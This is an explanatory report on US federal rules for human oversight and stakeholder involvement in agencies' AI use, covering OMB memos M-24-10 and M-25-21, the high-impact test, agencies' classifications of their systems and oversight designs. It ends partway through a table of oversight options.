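# Human oversight and stakeholder involvement requirements in national AI policy

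## The orders and memos that set the requirements

Human oversight requirements make government agencies keep people answerable for what the agencies' artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. Stakeholder involvement requirements give those with an interest in a system some way to be heard, including the people its decisions affect, the staff who operate it, unions, outside experts, companies and the wider public. In the United States, the federal rules cover agencies' own uses of AI, such as sorting benefit claims, looking for fraud, screening job applicants or picking out criminal suspects. They do not regulate private companies' own uses of AI.

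Most of the detail is in one memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB is the White House office whose memos turn presidential orders and statutes into duties for agencies. The memo is based on two Acts of Congress and two executive orders, and it takes effect only when each agency applies it to particular systems.

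### How a requirement reaches an agency

A duty can pass through five layers on its way from Congress to the office that runs an AI system.

| Layer | Who makes it | What force it has | What it takes to withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Binds the executive branch, OMB included | Another statute, or an expiry date in the text |
| Executive order | The president | Binds executive agencies, within the limits of statute | A later order, which a president can sign on any day |
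| OMB memo | OMB's director | Binds the agencies it covers, as an instruction from inside the executive branch | A later memo |
| Agency compliance plan and internal directives | The agency | Commit the agency's own staff | The agency's own revision, so long as the result still meets the memo |
| Individual use case | Program staff and the agency's AI officials | Applies the safeguards to one system in one job | A written waiver, or the system's retirement |

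Orders and memos can be short-lived. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House list of OMB memos dates M-25-13, which ordered a temporary pause on federal grants and loans, to January 27, 2025, and the memo that rescinded it to January 29. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which concerns the purchase of large language models, expires after two years unless the OMB director decides otherwise. M-25-21 has no such clause for the memo as a whole.

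Statutes are much harder to undo than orders and memos, but here they set rather few requirements. CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* reproduce the text of both statutes. The AI in Government Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, gave OMB 270 days to send agencies a memo on their use of AI. The memo had to cover agencies' policies for buying and using AI, including which officials are responsible for it; ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties and civil rights; and best practices against discrimination and unintended consequences. It also had to include a template for agency plans. Each agency then has 180 days to post either a plan for complying or a written statement that it does not use AI and does not expect to. OMB must update the memo every two years for ten years. The Act requires OMB to release a draft for public comment before issuing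 the first memo, but does not require this for updates.

The 270-day deadline passed in September 2021. OMB issued the memo in March 2024, two and a half years late. The section that set the deadline includes no penalty for missing it.

The second statute, the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, requires OMB to have agencies, except the Department of Defense, keep and publish lists of their AI use cases for five years from early 2023. A use case is one particular application of AI by an agency, and the later rules apply to each use case. When OMB writes its memo, the Act also requires it to consider advice from other agencies and interagency councils, privacy and civil rights experts inside and outside government, academics, and industry specialists. The Act does not name unions or the people affected by AI decisions, who are covered only if they count as "any other individual or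 entity the Director determines to be appropriate". OMB must also consider the principles of Executive Order 13960, and would still have to do so if a president revoked the order.

Neither Act requires a person to review an AI output, or an agency to hear an appeal or consult the public about a given system. Only the OMB memo sets out those duties as working rules. A later OMB director could drop them and still comply with the text of both Acts.

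### From Executive Order 13960 to M-25-21

The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020) is the oldest of these orders and memos. President Trump signed it as Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020, and it remains one of the stated foundations of M-25-21. Under its nine principles, federal AI should be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, responsible and traceable, regularly monitored, transparent, and accountable. Agencies must ensure that "human roles and responsibilities are clearly defined, understood, and appropriately assigned", and should maintain ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI whose performance or outcomes depart from its intended use.

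The order requires agencies to disclose relevant information to "appropriate stakeholders, including the Congress and the public", as far as practicable, but does not require agencies to consult them. Its only provision for hearing from the public concerns OMB's roadmap of future guidance, which was due within 180 days and was to include a schedule for public engagement "where appropriate". The order left OMB to decide who should hold the human roles, at what point in a decision they should act, and what power they should have to overrule the system.

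Executive Order 14110 told agencies to follow its principles while, "as feasible, taking into account the views of" industry, academia, civil society, labor unions, international allies and others. This went further on stakeholders than Executive Order 13960, which had not mentioned unions. The main provision on human oversight was again an instruction to OMB. Section 10.1(b) directed OMB to write guidance that would give every agency a chief AI officer and set minimum safeguards, including, where appropriate, public consultation and human consideration of adverse decisions.

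*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) carried out that instruction. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued it as memo M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. It was also the memo required by the AI in Government Act, and it created most of the structures and procedures that agencies still use.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not by itself end M-24-10, which also rested on the two Acts. On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise the memo. The order also gave officials 180 days to produce an AI action plan, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025). It focuses on American leadership in AI and does not require human oversight or stakeholder consultation. Vought cites it for the aims of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness,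 and national security". Agencies therefore still have oversight duties because OMB chose to keep them when it replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* presents the change as mostly continuity, and on structure that is right. Both memos require a chief AI officer, a governance board at large agencies, an annual inventory, and compliance plans every two years until 2036, often in the same words. The differences are smaller and mostly run in one direction:

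- Young applied safeguards to two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, where Vought has a single category, "high-impact AI".
- M-24-10 made governance boards meet at least twice a year and include officials responsible for equity. M-25-21 has neither rule.
- The minimum rank for the chief AI officer of a smaller agency fell from grade 15 to grade 14 of the federal pay scale.
- The officer's duty to bring "diverse perspectives" into decisions is gone.

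The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new memo describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An agency that had built its program under M-24-10 could keep nearly all of it, but the new memo gives fewer reasons to involve outsiders.

### Who carries the duties inside an agency

The Chief AI Officer (CAIO) oversees an agency's AI uses and tracks its decisions about risk. Under M-25-21, the CAIO sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, keeps a central record of them, and arranges for an independent review before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use. The CAIO can also grant a written waiver that excuses one use case from one or more required safeguards, and may not delegate that power. The same officer must promote AI adoption across the agency. This pairing of duties is awkward but not new, since Young had also told CAIOs to advocate for AI's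 benefits while managing its risks.

The 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must each also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and the CAIO is vice-chair. Members come from offices such as information technology, budget, legal counsel, privacy, and civil rights and civil liberties. The board is to consult outside experts "as needed and appropriate", but M-25-21 reserves no seat for unions or people outside government.

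Each agency must compile an inventory of its AI use cases at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The inventory is the natural place for outsiders to start, because it is hard to ask about a use case that isn't listed. The statutory requirement for the inventory expires in early 2028. Unless Congress extends it, only Executive Order 13960 and the memo will require the inventory after that.

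M-25-21 calls for "timely human review" of decisions that harm someone. An agency's plan or directive assigns that review to an office, which must then decide for each use case which employee reads the file and within how many days.

Agencies are still rewriting their own AI policies. The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI directive in October 2026, and Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported experts' alarm at a provision that lets the department's CAIO waive any requirement in the directive, even its list of prohibited uses. Because M-25-21 outranks the directive, the CAIO should be able to waive the memo's safeguards only as the memo's own waiver rules allow. The memo sets no such limit on waiving rules that the department added itself.

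### The seven minimum practices

The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Vought calls them minimum risk management practices. An agency must:

1. Test the system before deployment in ways that reflect real-world conditions, and plan for its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers purpose, data, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, an independent review, and a signed acceptance of the risk.
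3. Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible, for harm and for unexpected changes.
4. Train, assess and oversee the people who operate it.
5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe when practicable.
6. Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let end users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system.

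If a high-impact use case does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. The memo requires testing, impact assessment and training unconditionally. Appeals and feedback, the two practices that give people outside the agency a say, depend on what is "appropriate", and the memo gives no test for that. It covers the fifth practice, which the others depend on, in two sentences and a footnote.

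### Kinds of human oversight

M-25-21 does not define human oversight, and the phrase covers very different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the AI's output takes effect, as when a claims examiner reads the file and signs a denial that a model has recommended. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, software closes a valve in a plant, and an engineer at a console can open it again. Review after the fact begins once the output has taken effect, and may concern one person's case, as in an appeal, or the whole system, as when an auditor samples last month's decisions.

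Each arrangement has a different weakness. A human in the loop slows every case and adds little if the examiner approves the system's output without checking it. A human on the loop helps only if they notice the error in time. After-the-fact review leaves the harm in place until someone complains or an auditor happens to select the affected case.

Vought's memo allows all three forms of oversight and does not rank them. The footnote to the fifth practice gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable, but the agency must still work out suitable oversight and accountability for it. The monitoring and appeals practices provide review after the fact. An agency could therefore satisfy the memo without a person approving each output, provided it can defend the arrangement as suitable. Adding a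 reviewer does not exempt a system from the rules, because a use can count as high-impact with or without human oversight.

### Where things stand in late 2026

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. On July 9, 2026, the White House list of OMB memos included it and showed no successor, and agencies kept sorting their systems by risk after that date. In August, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the category that needs closer risk management (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). If the two-year cycle in the AI in Government Act runs from M-24-10, the next update is due by March 2028, though OMB can issue one sooner.

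Two executive orders of 2026 concern AI in general but do not change these oversight rules. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and their use in cyberattacks. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an earlier version, which the president declined to sign, would have allowed 90 days. The firm also notes that the thresholds for review are classified, so the government could widen or narrow them "without public notice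 or consultation". An agency that uses a frontier model to help decide benefit claims must still follow the same seven practices.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed the other order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in correspondence, reports, policy documents and websites. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation on the term. For now, "Super Intelligence" uses the existing definition of AI in title 15 of the United States Code. M-25-21 uses the definition in a different statute, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, so the new name does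 not change which systems the memo covers.

Agencies use the new wording inconsistently. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that a department cable extended it to emails, speeches and official titles but preserved legal language. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that both terms appeared on major departments' websites. Anyone looking for an agency's inventory or compliance plan should now search for both. The following sections use "AI", the term in the statutes and in M-25-21.

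## Deciding whether an AI use is covered

The seven minimum practices apply only to high-impact AI, so an agency must classify a use case before it owes anyone human oversight, testing or an appeal. M-25-21 scatters the test over several sections, but it comes down to five questions:

1. Is the system AI, as the memo defines it?
2. Does an exclusion apply?
3. Does the use fall in one of the 15 categories that the memo presumes to be high-impact?
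4. Is the AI's output a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects?
5. If a presumed use does not meet the definition, who signs that finding, and who hears of it?

The public disputes so far have mostly been about "principal basis", a phrase the memo does not define.

### What counts as AI, and what is excluded

The statutory definition of AI that Vought adopts covers systems that learn from data, systems that do tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and techniques such as machine learning. No system is too simple to qualify, so the definition covers a scoring formula with a dozen learned weights as well as a large language model. It does not cover software that only follows rules people wrote, or robotic process automation, which repeats fixed clerical steps.

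This distinction can matter a great deal in benefits work. A model that learned from old fraud cases to flag new claims is AI, but a program that rejects every claim above an income limit is not, although it may turn away far more people. In 2023, commenters on the draft of M-24-10 asked for a definition that expressly included automated decision systems. OMB declined because such systems do not always use AI, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

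The memo covers new and existing AI, including AI that a contractor runs for an agency. It applies to the functions that use or rely on AI, and not to the whole information system around them. It also leaves out several kinds of AI or AI work:

| Left out | Limit on the exclusion |
| --- | --- |
| AI that is a component of a national security system (a government system for intelligence, military or related purposes) | Separate policies govern these systems |
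| High-impact AI in the intelligence agencies | The memo encourages these agencies to follow the minimum practices anyway |
| Basic and applied research | Research to develop an AI application for agency use is covered |
| Regulation of AI use outside the agencies | The agencies' own uses of AI remain covered |
| Examining an AI product because its provider may be an enforcement target | Using the same product to investigate someone else is covered |
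| Metrics and standards for testing AI that the public or the whole government will use | Testing an agency's own application is covered |
| Common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor | The exclusion appears only in the definition of "AI system" |

The exclusion for national security systems drew many of the objections to the 2023 draft. Commenters feared that an agency could exempt a policing or immigration tool by citing a trivial security purpose, and they asked how the exclusion would apply to systems with both security and civilian uses. OMB replied that Executive Order 14110 required the exclusion and that federal law limits which systems count as national security systems. Vought kept the exclusion even after the order was revoked.

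A civilian department can also contain an intelligence office, such as the Office of Intelligence and Analysis at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* noted in early 2025 that the office's AI uses were missing from the department's inventory. The Department of Defense is also exempt from the inventory but must apply the minimum practices to its high-impact AI outside national security systems and intelligence agencies.

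The commercial-product exclusion is narrower than it looks, because it comes from the Advancing American AI Act's definition of an "AI system", while the memo's scope clause and its definition of high-impact AI refer only to "AI". An agency that used its word processor's AI assistant to rank benefit claims would therefore have a weak case for calling that use exempt.

### The 15 presumed categories

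AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for something an agency decides or does, and the result has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests. These are:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- the ability to get essential government services or resources
- people's health and safety
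- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets and resources, such as valuable property and classified or otherwise sensitive information.

To save agencies from starting afresh each time, Vought lists 15 categories of use that he presumes to meet this definition:

1. Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, government facilities, emergency services, fire safety, food safety and traffic control
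2. Movement of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
3. Attack or active defense that could cause significant injury
4. Transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents
5. Design, construction or testing of equipment and public infrastructure whose failure would endanger people
6. Medical devices, diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and the allocation or cost control of insured care
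7. Access to government facilities, or their security
8. Sanctions, trade restrictions and controls on exports, investments or shipping
9. Blocking, removing or limiting the reach of protected speech
10. Law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime, matching faces, monitoring social media, tracking people, and informing bail or parole decisions
11. Risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter or stay in the country
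12. Biometric identification of one person among many in public spaces
13. Applications and eligibility for federal services, benefits and loans, including fraud detection and penalties
14. Federal employment, including pre-employment screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and termination
15. Translation, when the responses are legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency's decision

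A use outside the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition. When OMB considered other designs in 2024, some commenters wanted an exhaustive list, and others wanted risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB answered that no list could cover every federal mission, that risk depends heavily on context, and that a definition with presumptions was simpler than tiers.

Vought presumes that AI uses in 15 listed categories are high-impact, but only if the AI "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". This condition weakens the presumption because it is also the hardest part of the definition of high-impact AI, and an official must decide whether a use meets it before knowing whether the presumption applies. An agency that thinks its tool only assists with decisions could record it simply as "not high-impact" and never write a determination, the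 finding that a presumed use does not meet the definition.

### What changed from M-24-10

Under M-24-10, a listed use was presumed to be covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence the outcomes". The official applied the "principal basis" test only when deciding whether to rebut that presumption.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
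| Presumed uses | Two lists of 14 | One list of 15 |
| What triggers the presumption | Control of the outcome, or significant influence on it | Being a principal basis for a decision or action |
| What the definition requires | For rights, a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity. For safety, an output that produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety | A principal basis for a decision or action that seriously affects any of six interests |
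| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the CAIO, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", in writing |
| When OMB hears of it | Within 30 days | On request |

The new list no longer names several of Young's categories, including election systems, emotion detection, monitoring of students, selection of people for financial audits, and recommendations on child custody. These uses are still covered if they meet the general definition, but an agency no longer has to rebut a presumption of coverage to leave one out. The new definition is broader than the old test for rights in one respect, because the decision need not concern a specific person. For example, a choice of which streets to patrol could qualify because of its effects on the people who live there.

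In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) argues that the new memo gives each agency more discretion. Langevin expects agencies to use that discretion unevenly, because some have technical staff and established review bodies while others are still writing their procedures.

### Who signs, and who is told

Under M-25-21, an official who finds that a use presumed to be high-impact is not must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the finding at any time but does not have to approve it first. M-25-21 also calls for risk decisions to be made at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably by officials who are accountable for the results of the use case. The manager who wants the tool may therefore be the person who signs the finding that exempts it from the safeguards.

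An official less senior than the CAIO can sign a determination that exempts a system from all seven minimum practices, which is odd because only the CAIO can waive even one of them.

The memo is inconsistent about what OMB must receive. The text requires CAIOs to provide determinations on request, but the table of deadlines at the end requires them to report determinations directly to OMB every year and within 30 days of significant modifications. Following the table is safer. The memo is clearer that each agency must publish a summary of every determination with its justification, to the extent that law and governmentwide policy allow.

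### How a human reviewer can take a system out of the rules

The word "a" in "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. Just Security read the same phrase in M-24-10 as covering any important factor in a decision, even if something else was the main reason. A footnote in M-25-21 leaves agencies room for a narrower reading, since it allows that AI may be part of a decision process in a presumed category without its output "actually" serving as a principal basis.

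An agency cannot exempt a system merely by pointing to a human reviewer, because a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". It can, however, argue that the reviewer makes the decision and the AI only assists. If that is right, the output is not a principal basis for the decision, so the use is not high-impact and none of the minimum practices apply, including the duties to train the reviewer, monitor the system and provide suitable human oversight. The memo then does not require the agency to check that the review works, even though the determination would no longer be sound if the reviewer later began approving every output.

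DHS was classifying systems this way before M-25-21. In an inventory published at the end of the Biden administration, it listed 39 of its 158 active uses as affecting rights or safety. Just Security found many cases in which DHS seemed to have excluded a use because a person reviewed the output. One was a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. DHS classed it as not rights-impacting because an agent looks at the output before acting, although the system's purpose is to start the process of finding and detaining people. DHS initially presumed that all its immigration uses affected rights, but withdrew many of those designations after applying the "principal basis" test.

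### How agencies have classified their systems

DHS posted its first inventory under the new memo in January 2026. It classed 51 of its active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Many of the 46 were at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). For most of them, DHS said that the technology supports decisions but is not the principal basis for them. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 78 law enforcement uses at CBP and ICE alone, and reported that DHS classed 35 of its law enforcement uses as high-impact. By those figures, fewer than half of the department's law enforcement uses are subject to the safeguards.

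The best-known of the 46 is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which ICE bought from the software company Palantir and began using in June 2025. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, commercial language models extract addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. Deportation officers then review the leads, decide which to act on, and share them to coordinate operations. DHS gives two reasons for the exemption: the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", and officers validate them before deciding what to do.

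Reporting on the tool describes a larger role. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. The outlet later published a version of the user guide. Its article *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports that ICE uses the tool to decide which neighborhoods to raid and that some of the address data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services.

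Both accounts can be accurate, because they concern different parts of the product. M-25-21 covers functions that use AI or rely on it. If the language models only clean up addresses, DHS can say that the map and the score are ordinary software. But a map that plots those addresses relies on the AI's output, and where officers go depends on the address they have. Elsewhere in the same entry, DHS lists "enriched leads" as the system's output, which is hard to reconcile with a tool limited to addresses. The entry gives no figures on how often officers reject a lead, though the claim that they validate each one may well be true. Varoon Mathur, a former senior AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see".

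ICE also uses a language model to summarize and sort tips from the public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* classifies this use simply as "not high-impact", although the model helps staff find the tips recommended for urgent handling. Sorting tips is not among the law enforcement activities listed in the memo, so DHS had a plausible ground for treating the use as outside the presumption. Uses outside the presumption do not require a written determination.

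Other agencies have also reclassified systems, some of them close to the April 3, 2026, deadline for applying the minimum practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Energy Department moved its two deployed high-impact uses to "not high-impact" in its April inventory. Both were Microsoft Copilot general-purpose AI assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

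These changes may be correct, although their timing looks bad. An assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for any significant decision. But staff can use Copilot for many tasks, and a single classification for the product is little help in judging a particular use, such as comparing job candidates. Agencies also differ in which uses they consider high-impact. The Labor Department's only high-impact use is a tool that removes personal information from records, which seems less consequential than finding addresses for deportation officers. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. That could be right if it uses no AI in its loan decisions, but the inventory alone does not confirm it.

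DHS revised its inventory in July 2026 and downgraded several more uses from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not", including CBP's "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity". According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), CBP gave no justification and erased the risk management information it had already filled in. Unless CBP published its reasons elsewhere or had legal grounds for withholding them, the lack of a justification falls short of the memo's rule on public summaries. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, called CBP's listing perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set".

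DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. It described the tool as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Because DHS gave a reason, outsiders can dispute it. The tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and an officer who sees a match to another identity could well treat it as a main reason to refuse the application. DHS also raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called "Answer Engine" to high-impact, the only upgrade in the revision.

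### Working through an example: AI that scores job applicants

In January 2026, ICE began using a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score each candidate. ICE classified the tool as high-impact and had retired it by July. The August guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could lead another agency to classify a similar tool differently.

Suppose an agency receives 400 applications for one post. A language model scores each against the crediting plan, the agency's list of what earns an applicant points. A personnel specialist certifies the scores, and the hiring manager sees the top 20.

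A language model is AI, and no exclusion applies unless the agency is part of the intelligence community. The presumed category for federal employment includes "pre-employment screening", and an adverse score affects access to employment, one of the six interests. The classification therefore depends on whether the score is a principal basis for dropping the other 380 applicants.

OPM's position, set out by its director, Scott Kupor, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), is that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Kupor calls this test "functional, not formal" and writes that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. The official's own review must supply the justification for the decision.

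He sets two conditions for scoring and ranking. An official must review the results against the whole application package and justify the outcome from the underlying record, so that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. Each score must also trace to elements of the crediting plan and to the applicant's own responses, and the official must be able to check this. If nobody can trace the scores, or if the AI is the sole scoring instrument and the official has no reviewable basis for certifying them, the use should count as high-impact even though a person signs.

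In the example, a specialist who opens only the top 20 files has no justification but the score for rejecting the other 380 people, so the use is high-impact by Kupor's own standard. A specialist who reads all 400 packages and records independent reasons could support a finding of not high-impact. At five minutes each, that would take more than 33 hours and use up much of the time saved. Kupor reduces this work by letting officials check how a score arose "in summary form", but this also makes it easier to certify a score without forming an independent judgment.

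These conditions are stricter than the memo's main message that agencies should adopt AI and that common hiring uses are generally not high-impact. They are not binding. Kupor states that the assessments are OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and "not official OMB determinations". He adds that nothing in his memo is meant to be more restrictive than M-25-21, which prevails in any conflict. Each agency must still make its own finding, and Kupor supplies model wording for it. In that wording, the signing official describes the workflow, explains why the output is not a principal basis, and agrees to revisit the finding if an audit shows that the review is not working as described.

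OPM's reading makes the presumption apply less often. Vought listed pre-employment screening even though a human official normally makes the final decision in federal hiring. If an official's adoption of the AI's result were enough to rebut the presumption, the presumption would hardly ever apply. Kupor avoids that outcome by requiring real review. But an agency can know whether review is real only by looking at what its officials do, and its duty to monitor ends once it signs the determination.

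Kupor's conditions also do not address patterns that specialists can miss when they read files one at a time. A specialist may find each score reasonable and not notice that the model marks down applicants with career breaks across the whole pool. Testing before deployment could reveal the pattern, but M-25-21 requires such testing only for high-impact uses. Some protections apply even when a use is found not to be high-impact. Kupor lists checks on veterans' preference, disability access, privacy and record-keeping, along with existing routes for reconsidering adverse eligibility decisions. Federal rules on validating hiring assessments also apply.

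### The argument over a narrow threshold

Supporters of a narrow reading want agencies to focus their effort on risky uses. The minimum practices take time and skilled staff, and smaller agencies may have few people who can do this work. Some commenters on the 2023 draft complained that its definitions could cover harmless uses, and OMB adjusted the wording and removed some items from the lists.

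Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues for speed in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He writes that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. An employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misuse while others get the benefits, so "many people freeze". Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr argues that when AI highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, the decision is still based on the résumé and the job requirements. This is persuasive for highlighting, but less so for a score that determines whether anyone opens the résumé. Starr does not estimate how many of the 87 days result from treating tools as high-impact.

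Critics answer that a tool can shape an outcome without deciding it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clarity of OPM's guidance, but objected that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will "pretty logically" have a large effect on who gets the job. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries also noted that several agencies had used the same reasoning in their inventories. Just Security argues that the threshold is based on the wrong thing, because the danger lies in the operation that the AI serves as well as in its output. An officer who weighs a dozen data sources may have no single principal basis for a decision, so adding more AI tools could make each one less likely to be covered. People also tend to defer to automated outputs (automation bias), which weakens the claim that the reviewer makes the decision.

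Supporters and critics, including Kupor and Anex-Ries, agree that a high-impact label does not ban a tool. Wrongly including a harmless tool takes up staff time and causes delay, but the harm from wrongly excluding a tool falls on the people it affects, who may never learn that it played a part. The narrow reading therefore seems reasonable for drafting job announcements or searching documents, but hard to defend for tools that rank or filter people, since reviewers are least likely to look at those the tool has already screened out. For those tools, an agency could keep the high-impact label and use the memo's allowance for practices "proportionate to the anticipated risk" to do a short assessment and a modest test.

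## Choosing who oversees the system and what they can do

After an agency classes an AI use as high-impact, it must decide who will watch the system, when they will step in, and what they can change. M-25-21 leaves most of these decisions to the agency, while M-24-10 was a little more specific.

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | Identify the decisions or actions that the AI may not take "without additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability" | Ensure oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
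| Fail-safe | Required wherever immediate human intervention is not practicable | Required for every high-impact use, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the product. Covers reading the output, acting on it, and combating problems such as automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system. Covers reading the output, acting on it, and managing risks |
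| Human review of the whole system | At least yearly and after significant changes, with new real-world testing and a reviewing office outside the project | Periodic, "where feasible", with no set interval |

Young's oversight clause required each agency to identify the decisions its AI could not make alone. An auditor could request the result and check the system against it. Vought's memo dropped that step and kept only the standard "suitable", which it does not define. Young's clause applied for only four months, from the deadline of December 1, 2024, until Vought's memo replaced it. That is too short to judge how well it worked.

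A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. Young's memo required one wherever a person could not intervene at once, since it might then be the only protection left. The requirement in Vought's memo covers more systems but is easier to avoid, because a fast automated system can now go without a fail-safe if building one is impracticable. It can also be hard to decide which state is safe, and neither memo settles that question. If a fraud model breaks down, for example, the agency can keep paying every claim to protect honest claimants or hold every claim to protect the budget.

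M-25-21's footnote on safety mechanisms that must act at once comes unchanged from M-24-10. People can still oversee such a mechanism, for example a system that closes a gas valve when it detects a leak. Engineers can set the reading at which the valve closes, test the system before use and review each activation afterward, and a named official can answer for the results. The footnote drops advance approval because delay would cause harm, so it does not cover a system that could safely wait for approval, even if nobody in the office is free to give it.

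The training clause no longer mentions automation bias, though agencies can still teach operators about it. Agencies must assess their operators as well as train them, so attendance records alone are not enough.

Neither memo sets qualifications for reviewers, requires a minimum time per case, or authorizes reviewers to overrule the system. Executive Order 13960 partly addresses the last omission with its principle on overriding or switching off AI, but it does not give that power to the employee reviewing the case.

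In M-25-21, "when practicable" applies only to the fail-safe, not to the basic duty to have human oversight. An agency can choose a light form of oversight and defend it as suitable, but it needs a waiver to have no oversight at all.

### Five ways to arrange oversight

Suppose an AI tool checks 400,000 benefit claims a month and stops payment on the 20,000 it flags as possible fraud. Checking one claim properly takes six minutes, and a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month. These invented figures show how much the main designs differ in the staff time they require.

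| Design | What speaks for it | Monthly cost in the example | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every output | A person sees every claim, including fraud that the tool missed | 40,000 hours, or 250 reviewers | Reviewers start approving routine cases by habit, and the tool saves little or no labor |
| Approve adverse outputs only | Nobody loses a payment before a person has checked the flag | 2,000 hours, or 12.5 reviewers | Nobody checks the 380,000 claims that the tool passed |
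| Check a random sample | It measures the error rate cheaply | 100 hours for 1,000 flags | Wrong flags outside the sample stand |
| Monitor the system, with a stop control | One person can halt a fault that affects thousands of claims | 720 hours to cover a 30-day month around the clock | Someone watching totals misses individual errors, or hesitates to stop a service that others need |
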